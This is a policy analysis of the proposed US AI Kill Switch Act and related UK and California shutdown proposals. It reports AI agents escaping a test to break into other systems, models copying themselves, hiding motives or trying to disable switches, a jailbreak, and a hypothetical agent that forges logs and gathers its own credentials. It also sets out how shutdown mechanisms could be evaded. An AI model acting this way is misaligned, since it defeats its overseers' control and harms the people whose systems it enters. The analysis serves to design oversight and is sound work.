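The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill if it operates such a system, offers it to third parties through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

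The bill also applies to companies that build products on someone else's model. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Monique Bhargava says this makes it broader than state AI safety laws. She doesn't expect the bill to affect ordinary business customers, because few companies earn $500 million from a model.

The revenue test may leave out new models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the test applies to each model separately, Anthropic would have had no duty to keep a switch for Fable 5 before 2027. Developers often replace their models within a year, so a model could be replaced before the duty began. The drafters more likely meant that a company qualifies through its established models and then has duties for all its expensive ones, but the wording allows either reading.

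The cybersecurity agency CISA could settle this, because it would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year. It would also have to consider whether it needs to cover companies whose work could advance AI's national security capabilities, including in cybersecurity. This is the bill's only reference to AI's cybersecurity capabilities, and it affects which companies have duties rather than when a system must stop.

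A developer that only publishes a model's parameters for download would probably have no duties, since a download is not a hosted service. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model might have to keep a switch for it, but only if the model cost enough to develop and earned the host enough money.

### From the switch to the order

CISA's rules would require companies to be able to stop a system from producing answers, cut off its users, shut it down, and suspend an account or pattern of use. Companies would need to be able to suspend accounts for suspected crimes and breaches of their own terms, as Anthropic did with the spies who used Claude in 2025. But the bill sets no deadline for suspending an account.

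CISA would also have to consider requiring a graduated response when there is a credible risk of a serious incident. The company could slow the system down, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it or shut it down. The company could also move users to a backup or an earlier version, much as Fable 5 already passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Disabling one capability looks most useful against hacking, because a company could stop a model from writing exploits and leave the rest of it running.

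Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, describes the approach as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". But under the bill, CISA only has to consider the graduated measures, and an order only has to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

The homeland security secretary could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred" and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, says it would let the government act on a credible risk of catastrophe. His description fits the bill's graduated measures better than the power to issue orders, because a risk alone would not permit an order.

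A company that receives an order must preserve the model's parameters and activity records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but asking does not suspend the order. The secretary then has five days to decide, and failure to answer in that time counts as a refusal. The company can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days.

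A company could therefore wait a week for an answer from the official who shut down its model. The court would have no deadline and the order would have no expiry date, so a shutdown could last as long as the 18-day one in June, or longer. The secretary would have to explain the decision to Congress, but not to the company. The bill's procedure is still better than the one used for the June order, because it requires a listed incident and gives the company a clear way to appeal.

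Penalties reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that earns $500 million a year from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could not defy an order for long. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year takes in more than the maximum daily fine and could in principle pay to keep its model running. The department can also have the attorney general sue, and a court order would be harder to ignore.

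The bill does not mention testing the switch. CISA would publish voluntary standards for shutting down a system. A company that discovers a technical defect has 30 days to correct it before it counts as a violation. This allowance is sensible if the defect turns up in a rehearsal, but it also seems to apply if the switch fails in an emergency. A compulsory yearly drill, like the regular tests in chemical plants, would be easy to add to the bill.

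### What counts as an incident

The bill lists four kinds of covered incident, all of which must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave. The four are:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
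- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A loss of control includes cases where a system disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure or another "high-stakes context", changes its own safety restrictions, or gains access to its own parameters without permission. A company must report any covered incident to Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it.

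None of the definitions mentions finding a vulnerability, writing an exploit or breaking into a computer. Project Glasswing could continue as before, so the bill mostly avoids the objection that a kill switch would stop defenders. But it also omits the break-ins that Lieu cites as a reason to pass it. CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) quotes him warning in August that advanced models were already carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other companies".

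Only the second definition requires harm. A system that hid a trivial action from a monitor would meet the third, and its developer would have to report it. But an intrusion that caused $50 million in damage might not count if the agent was pursuing the goal its user had set.

### The bill applied to real events

In a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors say the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face intrusion and the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, but it fits neither event well. One reason may be timing, since the copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The version Lieu introduced ten days later still excluded testing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out.

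OpenAI could rely on that exclusion. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the intrusion "occurred during an internal evaluation". The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in "a controlled environment", which the agents had left by the time they reached Hugging Face's servers. That argument seems reasonable, but the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

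OpenAI had also never offered outsiders the research model responsible for most of the intrusion, and Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. On a broader reading, OpenAI qualifies through its commercial models and then has duties for every system that cost enough to develop. The government could also argue from the role of GPT-5.6, which took part in the intrusion and which OpenAI had already offered to approved partners. If the government lost these arguments, OpenAI would not even have to report the intrusion.

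The June jailbreak fits none of the four definitions well. Fable 5 did not resist a shutdown or hide anything from a monitor, and nobody has shown that the jailbreak caused damage. Officials could argue that the model acted against Anthropic's instructions in a high-stakes context, but Anthropic could answer that the exclusion applied because Amazon's researchers were testing the model. The bill leaves the Commerce Department's export powers unchanged, so officials who could not show that a covered incident had occurred might use those powers again, which Lieu calls "a blunt trade instrument".

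The bill mostly excludes ordinary criminal misuse, because the AI system does what the criminal wants. The phrase "developer or operator" leaves some doubt, since the criminal's goals are not the developer's. If acting against the developer's goals were enough to count as a loss of control, nearly all misuse would qualify. Anthropic, which has banned about two accounts a day for malicious hacking, might then have to report incidents at a similar rate. The sponsors presumably did not intend this. A criminal attack would fit better under the second definition, but only if it killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage.

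The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal is probably the closest match. The agent was not taking a test, and nobody had asked it to enter the site without permission. OpenAI could argue, though, that the agent was still pursuing its user's goal of finding data on medical spending. If the break-in counted, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, 15 days after recording it and two weeks before it emailed the Australian government. But the report would have gone to Homeland Security, and the bill does not require companies to tell victims.

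Moran has also introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would probably cover more of these events. According to *AI models are escaping their cages*, developers would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones.

### The supporters' case

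Lieu's best argument concerns procedure. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure", he writes, and the June order is good evidence for that.

Lieu also compares a shutdown order to a recall of contaminated food, hazardous toys or unsafe cars. The comparison is a fair argument for having the power to order a shutdown, but a car maker facing a recall normally knows which part to repair. The bill does not require the secretary to tell a company what to fix before its model can return. Adding that requirement would help both sides, since Fable 5 came back after Anthropic built a classifier for one specific technique.

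Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues that no law guarantees that companies can shut their systems down. OpenAI's incomplete shutdown of its research model in July supports his argument, because a company can't comply with a duty to shut down its models unless it knows where they are all running.

Some supporters expect the bill to help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network thinks developers who can monitor and stop their agents will win customers from those who can't. Bhargava reports that some companies already ask AI suppliers for this ability in their contracts. But a contract does little for a stranger whose computers an agent breaks into, which is a reason to have a law even if customers can demand a switch themselves.

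Other supporters are more worried about systems that resist control. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute points to controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. The bill would count either behavior as an incident if it happened in ordinary use, but not if it happened in a test, where developers have the best chance of noticing it early. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, welcomes the bill as a first step and says more work is needed on the risk of human extinction.

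The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. That figure is weak evidence on whether voters want Homeland Security to decide when companies use it, which is the more disputed part of the bill.

### Whether attackers could use the switch

In the Washington Examiner, Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen describe a hypothetical AI system that disables air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators. They consider this scenario science fiction, and argue that a kill switch would not solve the problem and would create new risks for critical infrastructure.

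Their scenario does show how a switch could fail. If the switch runs on the same servers as the AI system, a system that controls the servers also controls the switch. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have been caught copying themselves, hiding their motives and trying to disable a switch. That is a good reason to keep the switch separate from the system it stops, as British regulators recommend for chemical plants, and to have a person who can physically disconnect the machines. The bill does not require either.

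The danger to infrastructure depends on who controls the switch. The bill leaves control with the company, which Homeland Security would order to cut off the model. An intruder in the department's network would therefore find no remote control to steal, unlike with the Clipper chip. That could change if CISA's rules gave the department direct access to companies' systems. The bill already lets officials use data from those systems to check that a company has obeyed an order.

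An attacker could still steal a company's own administrator access and shut the model down. That risk exists today, but it would grow if companies responded to the law by building one control that stops everything.

Forging an order might be easier. If a message that seemed to come from Homeland Security arrived at 3 a.m. demanding an immediate shutdown, the staff on duty might comply before checking it, because disobeying an order can bring fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill has no procedure for confirming that an order is genuine. It could require the department to use contacts agreed in advance and the company to call back before acting.

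An attacker could also try to provoke a real shutdown order. A group planning to attack hospitals might first arrange an incident involving the model that protects those hospitals, hoping that officials would switch it off. The plan would fail if officials suspended only the account involved in the incident, because the hospitals would still have the model's protection.

Kill switches built into chips are riskier than a switch at one developer, because one flaw or stolen key could stop many companies' machines, while a developer's switch affects only its own models. Under a 2024 proposal summarised by Slashdot, a chip would need a digital licence that a regulator renews remotely, and would slow down or stop if the licence expired. The proposal warned that criminals could exploit such a switch if its designers made mistakes.

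The same work discusses requiring several parties to approve risky AI training. A company could similarly require two people to approve a full shutdown, so that no single employee could cause one by mistake or under pressure. Getting a second approval would take longer, so the rule makes less sense for pausing a single agent, since an unnecessary pause does little harm.

### Lost service and the decision to shut down

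A genuine order could also do a lot of damage. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the bill raises concerns about business continuity. CISA would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but the bill does not explicitly require the secretary to consider that risk again before each order.

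Suppose that shutting a model down for a week costs its users $200 million, and that doing so in a real emergency prevents $2 billion in damage. A justified shutdown then saves a net $1.8 billion, enough to make up for nine needless ones. If officials were right less than one time in ten, the shutdowns would do more harm than good. If suspending a few accounts prevented the same damage at a cost of $2 million, the savings from one justified suspension would cover 999 needless ones. These figures are invented, but they show why the bill should do more than ask CISA to consider narrower measures.

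Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The Lieu and Moran bill clearly specifies who would use it. The bill also sets out a range of actions, from suspending one account to shutting down a whole system, but gives little guidance on choosing among them. The objection is strongest on when a shutdown is justified, because the bill defines loss of control very broadly and leaves "high-stakes context" undefined.

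Foreign governments are increasingly wary of Washington's apparent control over AI models used around the world, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The day before Lieu introduced his bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. The bill's name will not help them do that. Its published grounds for a shutdown might reassure other countries more than another unexplained export order would, but only the company could appeal, so a British hospital that lost access could not challenge the decision.

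Bhargava expects some opposition because adding shutdown functions to existing systems is expensive. The cost of a complete shutdown is probably modest for a company that runs its own models, given that Anthropic took two of its models offline within hours. Finer controls would cost more, and so would finding every copy of a model inside a large company.

### The other federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ from the AI Kill Switch Act mainly in timing, because they focus on what happens before a developer releases a model.

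| Bill | Power to halt or block | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order to restrict or shut down a system after a covered incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Summary published on 19 November; full text still to come at the end of that month |
| MONITOR Act | Refuse the approval a model needs before release | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
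| SAFE AI Act | Block a release; issue emergency orders to halt | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version as a system of transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and risk assessments. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's November revision includes the power to block models. Congressman Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, has not formally joined the new version.

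As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the three bills depend on whether a model is dangerous in general, with no separate test for hacking ability. A regulator could block a model because it writes excellent exploits, but that would also keep it from defenders. Regulators should also be able to approve limited access, as when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing what went wrong at OpenAI in July. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions against third parties. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of their hacking ability. A law that requires more testing also needs to require developers to monitor the tests and stop them when agents get out.

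The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as it became law, while most of its other measures would take 18 months. For more than a year, officials could therefore shut models down without the full system of evaluations to inform their decisions. That might still be worthwhile in an emergency, but the early orders would need a short time limit.

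None of these bills is close to becoming law. Lieu wants Congress to pass his before the current session ends in early January, but it has not left committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. If a bill doesn't pass this session, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Lieu will be in a stronger position then, because House Democrats will control the chamber and have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

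### A trigger for break-ins

Congress could write a trigger that covers break-ins without stopping defensive research. One version might read:

> A company must stop an AI system's task when it knows, or has reason to know, that the system has entered or tried to enter a computer, account or store of data without permission from whoever controls it.

This wording does not mention zero-days, which avoids a choice among competing definitions. It also does not require the AI system to exploit a flaw. OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, and a trigger limited to exploits could have missed those intrusions. Including attempts lets a company stop an agent before it succeeds. The phrase "reason to know" comes from the American export rule on hacking tools and would prevent a company from ignoring its own alerts.

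The law would need to exempt several activities explicitly:

- finding flaws, and proving them on one's own systems or in a contained environment;
- testing another organisation's systems with its consent, within the limits it has set;
- sharing details of a flaw with the maker or a coordinator in order to get it fixed;
- analysing an attack or removing an intruder from one's own network.

The last two follow the exemptions that negotiators added to the export controls in 2017. The company behind the tenant's AI agent would not have to intervene if the agent opened her own electronic lock and wrote a report for the manufacturer, but it would have to stop the agent if it then tried the same code on a stranger's building.

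The law should not exempt all tests. It could instead exempt a test only while its effects stay inside the environment built for it or on systems whose owners have agreed to take part. OpenAI could then let its models write exploits inside the test environment, but would have to stop any that reached Hugging Face.

Before an agent starts hacking work, a developer could require customers to list the systems they own or have permission to test. A monitor would then check each connection against the list and pause the agent if it went elsewhere. This is much closer to an objective measurement than guessing at a customer's intentions. Customers can lie about what they own, as the spies who used Claude lied about their employer, so the developer would also need to ask for proof of control over important targets.

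The list would cause some needless stops, because a company's website may depend on servers that belong to a dozen suppliers, and an agent may contact one of them for an innocent reason. Each needless stop would pause a single task for a few minutes while somebody checked, which is tolerable. But agents doing ordinary research can't work from a short list of approved sites. Their monitor would have to look for signs of an intrusion, such as the use of credentials that nobody gave the agent, and would miss more intrusions.

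| Event | AI Kill Switch Act as written | Trigger on unauthorised entry |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare tests exploits on its own code | No halt | No halt |
| Amazon's researchers jailbreak Fable 5 | Probably no halt | No halt |
| An agent breaks into the Medicare portal | Open to argument | Stop the agent |
| Agents under test break into Hugging Face | Probably excluded as testing | Stop the agents |
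| Spies use Claude to enter companies | Probably outside the bill | Suspend the accounts |
| A criminal runs an open-weight model at home | Outside the bill | No developer able to stop it |

The trigger would not help if nobody was monitoring the agent, so the law would also have to require monitoring of any system with hacking ability and network access, including during tests. Nor would the trigger deal with a model too dangerous to release at all, which is a matter for bills such as MONITOR and SAFE AI.

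The government's power could then be a backup. The company would have to stop the task within a set time, perhaps the 30 minutes in OpenAI's new procedure, and warn the victim within a few days. If it failed to stop the task, the secretary could order it to do so. An order against a whole model would require evidence that narrower measures had failed or could not work, and would expire after a few days unless a court extended it. Congress would also have to decide whether the rules apply when American intelligence agencies use AI to break into foreign networks, since they rarely have the owners' permission.

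## Shutdown powers in Britain and California

The American bills would mostly make AI companies switch off their own systems. In 2026, a group of British MPs proposed that ministers should also be able to shut down the data centres where those systems run, but the government refused. California's legislature passed a bill imposing a shutdown duty on developers in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Britain has many data centres but depends largely on foreign AI models, so a shutdown law there could reach mainly the data centres. A California law could also reach several of the companies that make the models, because they are based in the state.

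### A last-resort power over data centres

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled the British proposal as new clause 12 of the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which updates the rules that protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, from cyberattacks. Eleven other MPs, from the left of Labour to the Conservatives, sponsored the clause. It would allow regulations giving the secretary of state "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, during an "AI security or operational emergency", according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the record of the Commons debate on 16 June.

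To declare such an emergency, the secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe that a breach or failure had already affected an important computer network, and that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to it. The breach would also have to pose a catastrophic risk, which the clause defines as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

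Finding flaws or writing exploits would not trigger a shutdown, but misuse could, because the clause applies whether or not the AI system acted autonomously. The AI Kill Switch Act mostly excludes misuse. Ministers could also act before the catastrophe, as long as a breach had occurred.

The definitions exclude some systems that supporters worry about. The clause covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so it would not cover an unreleased research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. As drafted, the clause would help only once a system was in use and had contributed to a breach, though Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which backed the clause, as saying it would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI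 in Britain.

The clause is stronger on preparation. Data centre operators would have to install shutdown equipment, provide secure channels for receiving the order and hold regular emergency exercises. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) makes it an offence to fail in these duties. The AI Kill Switch Act requires neither drills nor a way to confirm that an order is genuine. After a shutdown, a British operator would have to report the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. OpenAI had no such rule in July, when it resumed its hacking tests two days after taking a compromised service offline.

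The limits on ministers are weaker. They would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. But a shutdown could last indefinitely, and ministers would not have to try a narrower measure first. The High Court could cancel the government's measures or award compensation, but the clause allows this only when officials step in because they suspect an operator of breaking the rules. An operator that obeyed the order would probably have to seek ordinary judicial review. Computer Weekly reported that operators would get as much notice as possible of a shutdown, but the clause requires written notice only after officials have acted.

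Under the clause, regulations "may" confer the powers, so passing it would not by itself have created a switch. A government that disliked the idea could have declined to write the regulations.

In the Commons, Sobel argued that having data centres in Britain allows the government to regulate them. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, was more worried about decisions made abroad, and cited the US order that had withdrawn Fable 5 from foreigners four days earlier. MPs voted on three amendments that day, but not Sobel's. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that they voted 255 to 77 against one requiring a strategy on dependence on foreign technology. The bill then went to the House of Lords.

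### The Lords' version and the government's refusal

In August, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tabled a revised clause. According to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), it would extend the duties to companies that deploy AI systems on a large scale. Anyone who failed to meet these duties could go to prison for up to two years, whereas Sobel's version had created an offence without setting a penalty.

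The revised trigger also covers a breach caused by any AI system operating from a data centre, including one a criminal has installed for private use. But the shutdown power still applies only to whole data centres and widely deployed AI systems, so on a literal reading ministers could stop the criminal's copy only by ordering the whole data centre to shut down. Adding the new penalties also changed the clause's numbering, but its cross-references were not updated, so the provision on the right to go to the High Court now refers to the wrong paragraph. Both mistakes would be easy to fix before the clause became law, and leaving them could cause difficulty in an emergency.

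Peers publicly called for the power in early September, describing it as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). A few days later, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) presented the view that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

The government rejected the proposal on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*, 2026). It explained that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere" (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also thought a British switch would do little to protect anyone, because he expects superintelligent systems built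 in the United States to overwhelm other countries.

This is a good argument against relying on a British switch to stop an American model, but it doesn't apply to a system that runs in a London data centre and is disrupting British hospitals. The government could reach those machines, and possible misuse in another country is no reason to leave them running.

A month later, ministers announced other measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They said they would extend two pilots that used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential flaws in government systems, and consider how companies should report near misses. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office expects these incidents could unfold faster and spread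 more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Supporters of a kill switch could use this prediction to argue for preparing one in advance.

On 19 October, the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as helping officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with the details left to later regulations. Peers defeated the government twice that month, but on other issues. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reported that the votes concerned regular reviews of the legislation and a register of threatening foreign powers. The bill was due for another major vote on 24 November. Britain still had no AI kill switch at the start of December. Ministers opposed the idea, and any such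 power would depend on regulations they would have to write.

The bill separately lets ministers direct regulated companies in the interests of national security. Ministers might be able to use this power to make a data centre disconnect a dangerous customer, but nobody would have been required to rehearse the disconnection.

### California's shutdown duty

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have made developers build the switch themselves. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy or modified version of the model under the developer's control. The duty would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded, because developers could not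 have stopped those. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to stop a customer's work.

The developer would have had to write down when it would use the switch, taking into account that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. In effect, each company would have set its own conditions for a shutdown. State officials could not have ordered one themselves, but the attorney general could have asked a court to intervene.

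SB 1047 would have covered large models still being tested, because its shutdown duty began before training. It is debatable whether the AI Kill Switch Act would cover them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted the rules to take account of how people use a system, such as whether it makes critical decisions or operates in a high-risk setting.

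The Amazon report and the attacks of autumn 2026 suggest that his point about smaller models holds for hacking. But it is mainly an argument for covering more models. The strongest models can still do things the others can't, and their developers can switch them off. In 2025, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require a shutdown capability.

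On 18 September 2026, a week after the British refusal, Newsom issued an executive order on independent oversight of AI and a kill switch. A governor's executive orders direct the state's own departments, so a binding duty on every large developer, like the one in SB 1047, would still need a law. Departments could give suppliers a commercial reason to build a switch, for example by making a tested one a condition of their AI contracts. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor can change the order.

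### When the company cannot or will not stop its system

A shutdown law works only if the order reaches someone who can carry it out. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper published in October 2026, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues examine what American authorities could do if the order didn't reach such a person. They describe six escalating responses, the last of which, cutting off the electricity, is the least precise and most costly.

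| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer, or the business using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
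| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force other companies to cut the facility's connections | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre landlords | Officials miss one connection, or their legal powers prove inadequate |
| 6. Cut power from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

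OpenAI had trouble with the first three steps in July, even though it owned the models and ran the tests.

The paper gives a hypothetical example of how officials might end up near the bottom of the ladder. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, retrains it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented hardware in a shared data centre. The licence gives the developer no control over the resulting agent, so it can't shut the agent down. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a complete list of its access. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs that show normal activity.

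The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not cover this firm, which is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from its agent. A duty to stop unauthorised break-ins would cover it, but if the logs were false, the firm might not learn of a break-in until a victim complained. Monitoring would work better if the agent could not alter the records, for instance because the data centre kept its own log of network traffic. A developer could also license a model for hacking work only if the developer kept some way to stop the resulting agent.

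Even then, the data centre's operator could turn off the rented machines. Cutting the power matters only if the operator refuses, can't be reached or has lost control of its own systems. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI system might deliberately cause this by deceiving or threatening the people involved.

They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. If private companies would not act, officials would realistically have to go to court, which takes time. Cutting the power might not work anyway, because in two recent events data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Officials would also have to cut off the backup supply, probably by sending someone to the site, and that person could disconnect the machines instead.

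The paper covers only American law, so its legal conclusions don't show what a British minister could do. It also assumes that the agent cannot quickly move to other computers, though it acknowledges that some agents apparently can. Moving may be fairly easy, because running a model takes much less computing power than training it, and the places that could host one are smaller, more numerous and harder to see. The paper also doesn't consider a threat to civilisation, in which case officials might ignore the legal obstacles.

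Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how to stop it. Sobel's clause includes drills and secure channels, so it deserves less of that criticism than the AI Kill Switch Act.

### Other customers in the same building

A data centre may serve hundreds of organisations that have nothing to do with the dangerous system. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, written for the financial industry, warns that closing one could interrupt trading, settlement and the systems firms use to measure their risks. The dangerous system might still keep running, because companies often spread important software across several sites so that a failure at one does not stop it. Traffic could move to another region, a backup could start up and queued tasks could continue.

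Suppose a data centre has 300 customers, one of which is running an AI agent that is attacking hospitals. Closing the building would cost the other 299 customers £10,000 an hour each, or about £3 million an hour together. Staff need three hours to find the right machines. They can leave everything running while they look, or close the building first and spend another three hours restarting it after the search. Closing it first would stop the attack three hours sooner, but the six-hour closure would cost the other customers about £18 million. It is therefore worthwhile only if the attack does more than about £6 million of damage an hour.

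If staff had rehearsed and could find the machines in 20 minutes, closing the building would cost about £10 million and prevent only those 20 minutes of damage, so it would be justified only if the attack were doing more than £30 million of damage an hour. The figures are invented, and they leave out the possibility that closing the building would endanger patients. But they suggest that the drills in Sobel's clause would be useful mainly for reducing the need to close a whole data centre.

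A-Team Insight recommends that companies keep a record of their AI systems, including the data each can read, the tools it can use and the accounts it holds. Operators should also be able to isolate a risky system without affecting other systems, revoke its credentials and freeze its queued tasks. Freezing the queue matters because an agent may already have sent other software instructions that can take effect after the model has stopped.

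### A model served from another country

Most of the models British organisations depend on come from American or Chinese companies. If the model runs abroad, closing a data centre in London does not affect it.

| Where the AI system runs | What a British shutdown order could stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| One British data centre | The system | Tasks it has already passed to other software |
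| Data centres in several countries | The British part | The system, perhaps more slowly |
| A foreign developer's servers | Access for British users | The model, including attacks on Britain |
| An attacker's own computers abroad | Nothing directly | The whole attack |

In the third case, the order could make matters worse, because British hospitals would lose a model that might help them repair their systems while an attacker in another country kept using it against them. Similarly, blocking OpenAI's services for Australians would not have stopped the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal, because the agent was running elsewhere.

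The United States could take Fable 5 away from users everywhere in June because Anthropic is an American company. California could similarly impose a duty on Anthropic and OpenAI because both have their headquarters in San Francisco. A country where the developer isn't based can usually switch a model off only within its own borders, unless it can persuade or pressure the company to do more.

The British government's October amendment may be a step towards such pressure. In the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. A foreign developer could come under the rules as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model. Smith complains that Parliament had very little time to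 examine such broad powers.

Britain could enforce these rules most easily against companies that want to keep British customers, which leaves out criminals and many publishers of open-weight models. Instead of complying, those companies could release their models in Britain later or not at all. Smith cites research that found developers had already delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. She blames regulation, though companies may have had other reasons too. If new powers lengthened those delays, British defenders would wait longer for models that attackers elsewhere might already be using.

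An agreement with Washington would avoid some of this. British officials who traced an attack to an American company's model could ask their American counterparts to have only the account used in the attack suspended. But the two governments would need to settle in advance what evidence is enough. They would also need to decide who handles requests at night, to avoid a delay like the day and a half Australia took to notice OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in.
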